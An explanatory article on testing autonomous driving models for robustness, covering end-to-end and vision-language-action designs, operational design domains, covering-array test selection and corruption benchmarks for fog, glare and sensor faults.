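# Testing driving models for robustness across places, vehicles and conditions

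## What driving models do and how their inputs can defeat them

A driving model is learned software that turns a vehicle's sensor data into a description of the road, a planned path, or both. Carmakers use such models in driver assistance, where a person stays responsible, and some companies run them in cars with no driver. Engineers train a model on recorded driving, then test it on other recordings, in simulators and on the road. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps working when the weather, place, vehicle or traffic differs from the training recordings. Robustness is difficult to test because engineers can try only a limited number of conditions, and the car will meet others.

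### From a camera frame to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older, modular design, in which four pieces of software process a camera frame in sequence. Suppose a frame from the forward camera shows a junction, a stop sign on the right and a cyclist about to cross. Perception draws a box around the sign, labels it with a confidence between 0 and 1, and estimates the cyclist's position and speed. Prediction forecasts the cyclist's movement over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to compute a safe and comfortable path, which here ends at the stop line. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. A detailed stored map often supplies the road layout, so perception has less to work out.

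Modular designs are attractive because engineers can debug or replace each module on its own, but one module's errors can carry over into the next. If the detector misses a sign at a junction, the planner receives a description of a junction without a sign and plans correctly for that junction. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector can earn as much credit for detecting a parked car far from the route as for detecting a cyclist on it.

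An end-to-end driving model is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. It receives each camera frame along with the car's speed and a route command. The command is needed because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the route turns left or goes straight on. Guan and colleagues trace the idea from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering, to UniAD, which keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as internal stages but trains them all to improve the final plan. An end-to-end model can therefore have internal stages that testers can inspect. The simplest versions, though, don't produce a detected sign to inspect, a limitation that *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) noted, so a tester learns only that the car failed to slow down.

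Most of these models are trained to imitate what a human driver did at each recorded moment. Competent drivers rarely drift half a metre off their line, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. If a small error by the model takes the car that far off, its next error is likely to be larger.

A vision-language-action model starts from a language model that takes in images. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the design as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). Here *x* is the input (images, lidar points, text instructions, the car's speed and steering angle), *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* is the part that converts its internal state into an action *a*. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. An encoder turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, the units a language model processes. The language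 model takes the tokens from all the cameras, together with the car's recent motion, and produces a short text that names a driving decision and its cause, such as stopping for a sign. A smaller network then starts with random noise and, guided by the images and the text, refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into a 6.4-second path. NVIDIA reports that the whole process took 99 milliseconds in its road tests. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

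Hu and colleagues also describe a dual-system design in which the language model reasons slowly and passes guidance to a separate planner, which can enforce physical and safety limits.

Testers can read the text, but it may not reliably explain the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the faults that remained after imitation training included invented causes and explanations that contradicted the planned path. NVIDIA added a round of reinforcement learning to reduce them. Such models have reached customers. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action system on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) adds that XPeng has tested cars with the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July.

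### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records colour and brightness at high resolution, so it is well suited to reading signs, but software has to estimate distance from the picture. Darkness, glare, low sun, and condensation or raindrops on the lens spoil the image, and fog reduces its contrast. Lidar sends out laser light and, in most designs, times the reflection to produce a cloud of accurately placed points by day or night. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, so the sensor records fewer points over a shorter range. Mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the beam, and very dark surfaces may reflect nothing back.

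Radar measures range, speed and angle with radio waves. It copes best of the three with darkness and bad weather, though *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) and *ObsDriveBench* (2026) both note its coarse resolution. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) describe how highly reflective surroundings return the signal by several routes and produce ghost targets, which are objects that are not there. They also list weather, ageing hardware, drifting calibration and errors in a sensor's own software as sources of bad data.

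Most designs combine sensors so that one can compensate for another, but this works better for some kinds of information than for others. In thick fog, a radar echo may show that there is an object at the roadside, but it doesn't show any lettering on that object.

### Who has to notice a failure

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For testing, the important distinction is whether a person or the system itself has to detect mistakes. Up to Level 2, the features assist a person who is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, and who must supervise constantly, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on SAE's chart. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must take over on request, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator. The software therefore has to detect that it cannot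 continue, and do so early enough for the person to respond. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area. Such limits are part of its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. A Level 5 system needs no human driver and has no such limits.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, regardless of what people do. A driver using a Level 2 system still counts as the safeguard even while looking at a phone.

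The same family of models can be used for both driver assistance and automated driving. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo-R1 as a step towards Level 4, yet Kundu, in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars*, reported the company's plan to introduce Alpamayo in a Mercedes-Benz with "Level 2++" driver assistance. The plus signs are not part of SAE's scale. A missed stop sign is the same error in either car, but in a Level 4 car nobody is there to catch it, so releasing one requires more evidence.

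### One stop sign and four kinds of difficulty

Fog can degrade a camera's image of a stop sign even when the sign is ordinary and in its usual place. This is a natural corruption, an unintended degradation of the sensor data.

In Japan, the stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards. If a car whose model was trained on American roads is shipped there, the signs will differ from those in its training data at junction after junction, even if the camera images are flawless. Engineers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. The term applies to collections of data and not to a single image.

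An out-of-distribution input, by contrast, can be a single image unlike those in the training data. For example, a lorry on the motorway might be carrying a stop sign to roadworks, with the sign facing outwards. The detector may correctly identify the sign, and the car may then brake for it in fast traffic.

Finally, somebody puts a sticker on the stop sign at the junction, with a pattern designed to make the detector identify a different sign or none, although a passing driver can still read "stop". This is an adversarial input, one that a person has chosen or altered on purpose to make the model fail, usually after a computer search for a pattern that works.

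The four terms overlap because two concern the cause of the problem and two concern the training data. If the training recordings contain no fog, for example, the foggy sign is also out-of-distribution. The terms are still worth distinguishing because they call for different tests. Engineers can add artificial fog to stored images in graded amounts, and they can go to Japan to photograph signs. The sign on the lorry is harder to test for because somebody must think of it or happen to record it. The person with the sticker can respond to whatever defence the engineers build.

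A detector can have high average accuracy and still fail in any of these ways. Suppose it is tested on 10,000 images with one sign each, and 50 of the images are foggy. It could miss all 50 foggy signs and still find 99% of the signs overall, as long as it missed no more than 50 of the others. The problem is worse for the Japanese sign, because a test set collected in America has none, so the detector's performance on them doesn't affect the average at all. The same is true of the lorry. The average is also a poor guide to the sticker, because nobody selected the test images for being hard, whereas an attacker looks for the hardest image available. Engineers can reveal failures in fog by reporting a separate result for each slice, a subset of driving that shares a condition, but they can't do this for slices they haven't collected.

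Scores for whole drives have the same weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. Two of the models had the same overall score of 0.46, but one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

### Scoring a component

A component-level result shows whether one part, such as the sign detector, did its job, while a system-level result shows whether the vehicle then behaved wrongly. Either kind of failure can occur without the other. If the detector misses a stop sign in one frame, the car may still stop as it should because the detector finds the sign in the next frame or the stored map contains it. Behind the lorry on the motorway, the car behaves wrongly even though the detector is right.

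Component-level tests of a detector usually start by measuring how much its predicted box overlaps the true box, which a person has marked around the sign. The tester divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). For example, if two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. Testers use the same ratio for irregular areas, such as the drivable surface.

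The tester then sets a threshold, often 0.5, above which a predicted box counts as a hit. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. A sharp fall in average precision for stop signs therefore causes a smaller fall in mAP, which also includes cars, pedestrians and the other classes.

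### Letting the model drive

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data, and its output does not change what happens next. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. The standard measure is path error, the distance in metres between the points of the planned path and the points where the human driver went. Testers either average it over the path (average displacement error) or take it at the last point (final displacement error). Some let the model propose several paths and count only the closest, although a real car has to follow one path without knowing which will turn out closest. On its hard cases, *Alpamayo-R1* reports a best-of-six error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without the reasoning text.

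In a closed-loop test, the model drives and its actions change what it receives next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality, but says safety confines it to simulation. Some developers also run road tests. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test cannot measure how errors accumulate, how other road users react, or how the model recovers from a mistake.

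A driving model can plan turns well on a benchmark and still fail when it has to drive through them. Gao and colleagues tested four models that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges four-second plans made from recorded frames. On NAVSIM's turns, 86 to 95% of the models' plans succeeded. When the same models had to drive through turns in three simulators, they passed between 9 and 68%, even under a more lenient rule, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. The researchers then changed the car's position or angle at the entry to junctions where a model normally passed the turn. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference, but rotating it by 4 degrees towards the model's weaker side made the model fail between a fifth and a third of these turns. Recorded frames seldom show a car at such an angle, because the human driver was steering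 it properly.

Closed-loop pass rates depend on the simulator as well as the model. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, and models tended to do best in the simulator where their developers had trained them or reported their results.

Open-loop tests seem good for ruling out weak models but poor for confirming that a model is strong. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven models and found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving). They also cite an earlier result by Li and colleagues, in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no picture of the road, matched the best path errors of its day. NAVSIM's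 score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight models. However, that correlation only shows that the score ranks the models well, and all of them could still turn badly. The ranking also did not hold in Gao and colleagues' tests, where the model with the lowest NAVSIM score of the four passed the most turns in two of the three simulators, narrowly in one of them. *DriveE2E* (2025) defends open-loop tests when the recorded situations are hard and varied enough. In its own comparison, the model with the largest path error also drove worst, but the model with the smallest error did not drive best.

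Collision rate is the share of plans or drives that end in a crash, or the number of crashes per kilometre, and the figure depends on the denominator. In an open-loop test, it measures only whether the planned path runs through the recorded positions of other road users, who cannot brake or swerve in response. Even in a closed-loop test, it can miss most failures. In Gao and colleagues' study, the car hit no other vehicle in nine of ten failed turns. Most often it left the road or struck a fixed object at the roadside.

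The driving score that Wang and colleagues used multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits one pedestrian but completes its route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route with no infractions.

The measure for adversarial inputs is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack has its intended effect. Readers need to know which effect was counted to interpret the rate. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the detector in 80 of 100 frames, but the car still stops in 95 of 100 approaches. The attack success rate is 80% at the component level, where the effect is hiding the sign, and 5% at the system level, where the effect is making the car fail to stop.

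## Describing where the vehicle will drive and choosing the tests

A collision rate or an attack success rate holds only for the conditions in which somebody measured it. Engineers therefore first write down the car's operational design domain (ODD), then choose tests from inside it and around its edges.

### Writing the domain down

*Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides a shared vocabulary for describing where a vehicle will drive. Engineers usually call it ISO 34503. It is mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. ISO still lists the first edition, published that August, in its catalogue.

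ISO sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, such as zones, junctions and the drivable area. A traffic light counts as scenery because its position is fixed, even though its state changes. Environmental conditions are the weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Each group is divided into finer attributes. The drivable area, for example, has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface, and lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. Engineers may add their own attributes if they justify where these belong, and they must give an objective way to measure every attribute they use.

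To write an ODD, an engineer works through these branches and states which values the system can and cannot handle. Naming a branch includes everything below it. An ODD that permits "rainfall" alone also permits a cloudburst, so the ODD for a car that can handle only light rain needs to state a limit (ISO's example is 2.5 mm per hour). An ODD that names a district includes every street in it unless the engineer excludes some. A limit can also depend on another attribute. In one of ISO's examples, the maximum speed is 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

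Part of the ODD for an imaginary driverless taxi might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | One mapped city | The harbour | Position on the stored map |
| Road type | Motorways, primary and local roads | Spaces that cars share with pedestrians | Stored map |
| Rainfall | Below 2.5 mm/h | 2.5 mm/h or more | Rain sensor on the windscreen |
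| Light | Day, and night under street lamps | Unlit roads at night | Camera brightness and stored map |
| Lane markings | Clear or blurred | Temporary or absent | The lane detector |
| Speed | Up to 100 km/h when dry, 70 km/h in rain | Anything faster | Speedometer and rain sensor |

The ODD is a specification of the system. ISO has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where a company intends to use it. ISO's text is inconsistent about which is larger. ISO first states that the target domain often contains more than the ODD, and later that the ODD should generally contain the whole target domain. The first statement seems to describe practice and the second a requirement. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

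### Noticing that the car has left the domain

While driving, the system has to compare conditions with its operational design domain (ODD). ISO says it should predict an approaching limit early enough to act. It can then ask a person to take over (at Level 3), continue in a restricted mode, such as driving more slowly, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. During trials, a safety operator or remote dispatcher may watch the conditions instead. The standard does not cover how the car should monitor these conditions.

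Some attributes are much easier to monitor than others. The taxi can look up the road type on its map. Rain is harder, because a windscreen sensor responds to drops on the glass, and engineers have to work out how its readings relate to millimetres of rain per hour. Lane markings are harder still, because the taxi can check them only with its own lane detector. If the detector mistakes a line of fresh tar for a lane marking, it may report clear markings with high confidence, and the taxi will continue as if it were inside its domain. A second source, such as markings stored on the map, would reduce this risk as long as the map matches the current markings.

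ISO asks for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. For the rain limit, a tester could run the taxi in 2 mm/h of rain and check that it drives normally. In a second test, the rain would increase from 2 to 4 mm/h during the trip, and the taxi should react in time. Finally, the tester would try to start a trip in a downpour, and the system should prevent it.

### From a sentence to a test

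An ODD lists driving conditions, but not how the car and other road users behave in them. Engineers turn one set of conditions into a scenario by adding that behaviour, including the events that trigger each action. They usually write the scenario in words first, then in numbers.

A functional scenario describes a situation in plain language. For example, the car approaches a junction with a stop sign in light rain, and a cyclist crosses from the right. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The car's speed might be 30 to 50 km/h, the cyclist's speed 10 to 25 km/h, and the rain 0 to 2 mm/h. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing point, the cyclist might be 5 to 40 metres from it. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, such as 42 km/h for the car, 18 km/h for the cyclist, 1.5 mm/h of rain and a distance of 22 metres. With these values, a car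 that ignored the sign would reach the crossing point about a tenth of a second before the cyclist. ISO 34503 also names an abstract level, which is between the functional and logical levels. Engineers write abstract scenarios in a formal language that software can read.

Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a test track. Even with coarse steps of 1 km/h, 1 metre and 0.5 mm/h, this one logical scenario contains 60,480 concrete scenarios. They differ greatly in difficulty, since in many the cyclist has passed long before the car arrives.

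ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, deals with hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. It classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A stop sign in clear weather is known and, for a working detector, not hazardous. The same sign in fog is known and hazardous once tests show that the detector misses it. A lorry carrying a stop sign along the motorway is hazardous, and it is unknown until somebody thinks of it or records it. A new style of bus shelter that the car would handle correctly is unknown but not hazardous.

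Developers can reduce a known hazard by improving the model, adding a sensor or excluding the condition from the ODD, although excluding fog, for example, only helps if the car can detect fog. They have to find an unknown hazard before they can reduce it, and the car is no safer until somebody acts on the discovery. Developers can't directly count the hazards they haven't found, but statistical methods can give rough estimates.

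### Counting the combinations

Suppose engineers describe a domain with ten attributes: road type, junction type, lane markings, road surface, rain, fog, light, traffic density, speed limit and the kinds of road user present. If each attribute has five possible values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, a simulator would need more than 18 years to run each combination once.

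Testers need far fewer tests if they require only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test. For example, one test might combine heavy rain with a roundabout, and another heavy rain with a motorway. The table of such tests is called a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) defines each row as a test and each column as an attribute. In an array of strength *t*, any *t* columns contain every possible combination of their values at least once, so covering every pair requires strength 2.

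The array needs at least 25 tests, because two five-valued attributes have 25 pairs of values and each test contains only one of those pairs. For up to six attributes, 25 tests are enough. To build the set, a tester numbers the values of each attribute from 0 to 4 and makes one test for every choice of two numbers, *a* and *b*, in that range. In each test, the six attributes take the remainders of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b* after division by 5. The values of any two attributes determine *a* and *b*, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one test.

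A seventh attribute doesn't fit in a set of 25 tests. Each pair of values can occur only once, so each value occurs in five tests, and any one test shares its value of a given attribute with four others. Those four must be different for each attribute, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. Six attributes therefore account for all 24 other tests, leaving none for a seventh.

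In *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues give 29 as the exact minimum for seven attributes. Ten attributes need at least that many, since deleting three columns from a ten-attribute array leaves a valid array for seven. The tables in Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, put the minimum for ten attributes between 29 and 36, and 36 is the size of the smallest array known at the time. The tables also show how quickly the number grows when testers want to cover combinations of more than two values:

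| Values in each combination | Tests needed, at least | Smallest known array (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 36 |
| 3 | 145 | 185 |
| 4 | 725 | 1,245 |
| 5 | 3,625 | 8,169 |
| 6 | 16,875 | 44,368 |

The exact minimum number of tests is generally unknown except for pairs of two-valued attributes, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Settling even a small case can take a lot of computing. Hiess and Kampel needed almost 512 days of computation, together with some theory, to show that 17 tests are too few to cover every combination of three values among 17 two-valued attributes. Charles Colbourn's online tables of the smallest known test-set sizes went offline in 2025 after he retired, but Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, points to a copy from November 2024.

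Unlike in this example, attributes usually have different numbers of values, as NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016) notes. The minimum number of tests is then at least the product of the two largest of these numbers, so attributes with eight and five values require at least 40 tests. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as heavy snow at 25 °C, and testers need software that can leave them out. They should keep combinations that are illegal but possible, such as a pedestrian on a motorway, because the car has to cope with them.

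### Hazards that the tests miss

A set that covers every pair can still miss a hazard that requires three conditions at once. At night, the headlights of oncoming cars can reflect off a wet road and hide the lane markings. The glare needs darkness, water and oncoming traffic together. With two values for each, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Road surface | Oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
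| 1 | Day | Dry | No |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Wet | No |

The four tests include every pairing of night, a wet road and oncoming traffic, but none combines all three. A model that loses its lane only when oncoming headlights glare off a wet road at night would pass all four.

The gap is larger in the ten-attribute example. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 36 tests can contain at most 36 of them, so the set misses at least 71%. The tester's arbitrary numbering of the values determines which ones it misses. An engineer who suspects the glare can add a test for it, but a three-way hazard that nobody suspects will appear in the set only by chance.

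Testers can use a stronger array. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of software failure reports in which most failures came from combinations of no more than four to six inputs. For ten five-valued attributes, covering every combination of six would take up to 44,368 tests, less than 0.5% of all possible tests. But it is doubtful that the finding carries over to driving models. A program often treats all inputs within a range alike, so one test can stand for the whole range. A driving model receives images, which vary continuously, and it may detect a stop sign in 0.5 mm/h of rain but miss it in 2 mm/h. If the tester has defined both as "light rain", a test at one rate doesn't show whether the model would detect the sign at the other.

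An array of any strength will miss a hazard whose attribute isn't on the list. None of the ten attributes describes what lorries carry, so even a tester who ran all 9,765,625 combinations would only place the car behind lorries carrying no stop signs. ISO 34503 might not have prompted anyone to add the attribute, because an engineer could easily take its entry for "movable signs" to mean roadworks signs standing on the verge. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur where the car drives. A car behind a lorry carrying a stop sign would also meet every condition in its written ODD, so monitoring those conditions would give it no reason to hand over or stop.

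Adding attributes to the list requires few extra tests. In the work of Colbourn and colleagues, the smallest known array that covers every pair of values grows from 36 tests to 38 when the number of five-valued attributes rises from ten to twelve, while the number of possible combinations grows from about 10 million to 244 million. The number of tests is therefore rarely a good reason to leave an attribute out. The main difficulty is thinking of the attributes, although making the simulator reproduce each one can also take a lot of work.

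### Deciding what to test first

Engineers set priorities by asking how often the car will encounter a condition (exposure) and how badly a failure under that condition could hurt someone (severity). ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics, adds how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A driverless taxi has no driver to correct a mistake, so severity and exposure matter more.

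Exposure should be calculated for the whole fleet. Suppose a vehicle meets a lorry with a visible stop sign once every million kilometres. A private driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would meet one every 67 years. A fleet of 500 taxis, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would meet one about once a week. Braking hard for the sign on a motorway can cause a serious rear-end collision, so this scenario deserves a test despite its rarity.

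Multiplying the exposure to each condition gives the exposure to a combination only if the conditions are independent. If 1% of driving takes place in fog and 2% on ice, multiplying gives 0.02% for both together. But both are more likely on cold, still mornings, so the true figure could be many times higher. Covering arrays don't help estimate exposure, because they give common and rare combinations similar weight. For the same reason, the share of failed tests in an array is a poor estimate of how often the car would fail on the road.

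Past frequency is a poor predictor of deliberate attacks, because attackers choose when and where to act. Engineers instead consider what an attacker would need. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity, includes a method that rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment it requires. Putting a sticker on a stop sign takes a printer and a few minutes at the junction. Computing a pattern that works is harder and may require a copy of the detector or a similar one. Once somebody publishes such a pattern, others can print it, so engineers should repeat the rating when new attacks appear.

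An attacker can also make a failure more severe by choosing a junction with a poor view of crossing traffic, and can wait for a wet night if the sticker works best then. A three-way combination that deserves low priority as a natural hazard may therefore deserve high priority as part of an attack.

Exposure, severity and the attacker's means determine what to test first. After the tests, engineers can also use the measured failure rate for each condition to decide what to fix first.

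### Where the tests come from

Engineers can draw scenarios from several sources, each with its own gaps:

| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert lists | Foreseeable hazards, including attacks that nobody has yet tried | Anything the experts didn't think of, and reliable frequencies |
| Crash records | Situations that have already hurt people | Near misses, and situations that confuse software but not people |
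| Fleet logs | Real conditions and how often they occur | Places where the fleet hasn't driven, and events that the cars didn't save |
| Combinatorial sampling | Every pair of listed values, however rare | Unlisted attributes, most three-way combinations and frequencies |

Crash records mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers. They help identify dangerous junctions and common kinds of collision, which an automated car will also face. But they can miss situations that confuse an automated car and not a person. For example, a person following a lorry that carries a stop sign understands that the sign is cargo and keeps driving, so there is no crash to record.

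Fleet logs come closest to the conditions the car will meet, but they contain only what the cars save. Storing all the sensor data from a large fleet is expensive, so developers often set the cars to save a recording only after an event such as hard braking or a driver taking over. If a car fails to detect a stop sign and drives through an empty junction without slowing, neither event occurs, and the recording may be lost. Logs also cover only the places and conditions the fleet already drives in. An American fleet's logs contain no Japanese stop signs, although an expert who has driven in Japan could easily add them to the list.

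Combinatorial sampling depends on the other sources for its attributes and values. It can then produce combinations that experts wouldn't bother to write down and that a fleet might take years to encounter. It also needs scenarios to apply them to, since an array that lists only weather and roads doesn't specify whether a cyclist stops or swerves. Testers can add such behaviour as another column.

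It therefore makes sense to use the sources together and to revise the list as they produce new material. Under ISO 34503, developers may widen or narrow the ODD repeatedly during development. If a taxi records the stop sign on the lorry, an engineer can add "signs carried as cargo" as an eleventh attribute, and the next array will combine it with every road type, rain level and lighting condition on the list.

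## Testing against bad weather, poor light and sensor faults

Testers usually take recordings made in good conditions, add an artificial corruption such as fog or a dead camera, and run the model on both versions. Since nothing else differs, any change in the output comes from the corruption. Real recordings are hard to compare this way because a fleet might drive for years before it recorded the same junction in both clear air and dense fog, with the same cyclist in the same place.

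### Making the corrupted data

The tester first chooses which corruptions to apply. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause, with a separate category for faults that act together, which helps testers avoid covering only weather. Their open-source toolkit adds 94 kinds of fault to recordings (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four severities. It can limit a fault to consecutive frames, so a tester can see whether the model recovers afterwards.

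Severity should be measured in a physical unit so that readers can relate the results to weather on a road. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) grades simulated fog by visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. In fog with extinction coefficient *β*, a share *t* = e^(−*βd*) of the light from an object at distance *d* reaches the camera. The simulator sets each pixel to *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *J* is its clear-weather value and *A* is the brightness of the fog, so distant objects fade more than near ones. Visibility is ln(20)/*β*, or about 3/*β*. In the densest of the three fogs, visibility is 50 metres and *β* is about 0.06 per metre, so a stop sign 30 metres away keeps 17% of its contrast. The simulator uses the same *β* for lidar, but laser light travels out and back, so the share of the signal that remains is e^(−2*βd*), or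 3% at 30 metres.

Other benchmarks use numbered presets. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such algorithmic fog, which is meant to stress a model, from simulations that use distance and light. Mixing the two makes it hard to match the fog across sensors. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combined lidar fog from a physical simulator with camera fog from an image-editing library. Its hardest lidar setting seems to correspond to a visibility of about 50 metres, but the camera preset has no stated visibility, so the fog may differ in density between the two sensors.

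The corruption also has to be consistent across cameras, frames and sensors. Fog should affect every camera and the lidar, and change slowly from frame to frame. Mud should stay at one spot on one lens and not affect the other sensors. If a tester generates the fog independently for each frame, the images flicker, unlike in real fog, and a model that compares frames may fail because of the flicker alone. In a closed-loop test, the simulator has to add the corruption during the drive, because each new image depends on what the car has just done.

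### Turning the results into a score

Suppose a tester measures a model's error *E*(*c*, *s*), such as the share of stop signs it misses, for each corruption *c* at each severity *s*. Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so the tester divides by the errors *E₀*(*c*, *s*) of a fixed reference model:

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E₀*(*c*, *s*)

The mean corruption error is the average of CE(*c*) over all corruptions. A value below 1 means the model generally makes fewer errors than the reference.

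The share of clean performance retained compares a model with itself. It is the average score on corrupted data divided by the score on clean data, a ratio that *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) uses for image classifiers. In this invented example, each corruption has one severity, and the upper rows give the percentage of stop signs found:

| | Share of driving | Reference | Model A | Model B |
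|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Darkness | 20% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Rain | 8% | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Fog | 2% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Mean corruption error | | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Clean performance retained | | 63% | 81% | 74% |
| Signs missed, weighted by exposure | | 18.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |

Model A's corruption errors are 30/40 in darkness, 21/30 in rain and 30/60 in fog, which average 0.65. It beats model B on both standard measures because it is much better in fog. But this car spends ten times as long in darkness as in fog, and model B misses fewer signs when each condition is weighted by its share of driving.

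Model B misses six out of ten signs in fog, which the weighted average doesn't show. Unless the operational design domain excludes fog, the fog slice needs its own limit, regardless of the average.

### Questions about corrupted images

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models to see how camera corruption affects a model's answers and its confidence in them. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA-4B is a model for answering questions about driving, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B is NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, which can also answer questions.

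The questions came from four benchmarks. DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini has questions about the objects in several camera views, including how many there are, and GPT-4 helped grade the free-text answers. STRIDE-QA Bench has questions that require measurements from consecutive frames, and a location counts as correct if the distance is within 25% and the heading within 10 degrees. The researchers used 1,000 to 1,117 questions from each of these three benchmarks. The fourth, Open Spatial Reasoning, has questions about where things are in a single image. It has only 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2 points.

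The researchers corrupted each image in four ways. They added glare as a bright blob at a random spot and fog as a patchy white haze. They smeared the image sideways to imitate motion blur, and blurred two to four oval patches to imitate lens occlusion. The fog's thickness did not depend on distance, so a nearby car faded as much as a distant one. They also chose a random severity for each image, so the fog could differ between consecutive frames.

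Accuracy on DrivingVQA hardly changed. No model lost more than 2.2 percentage points under any corruption, and DriveFusionQA gained slightly under all four. A stable score doesn't show that a model coped with the picture, though, because a model may be able to answer some theory questions from the rules of the road alone. NuScenes-QA-mini depends more on the image, and there the losses were larger:

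| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion | Calibration error, clean / glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% | 49.5 / 63.4 |
| Gemma4 | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 54.7 / 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% | 29.5 / 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.8 / 22.0 |
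| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 19.1 / 21.9 |

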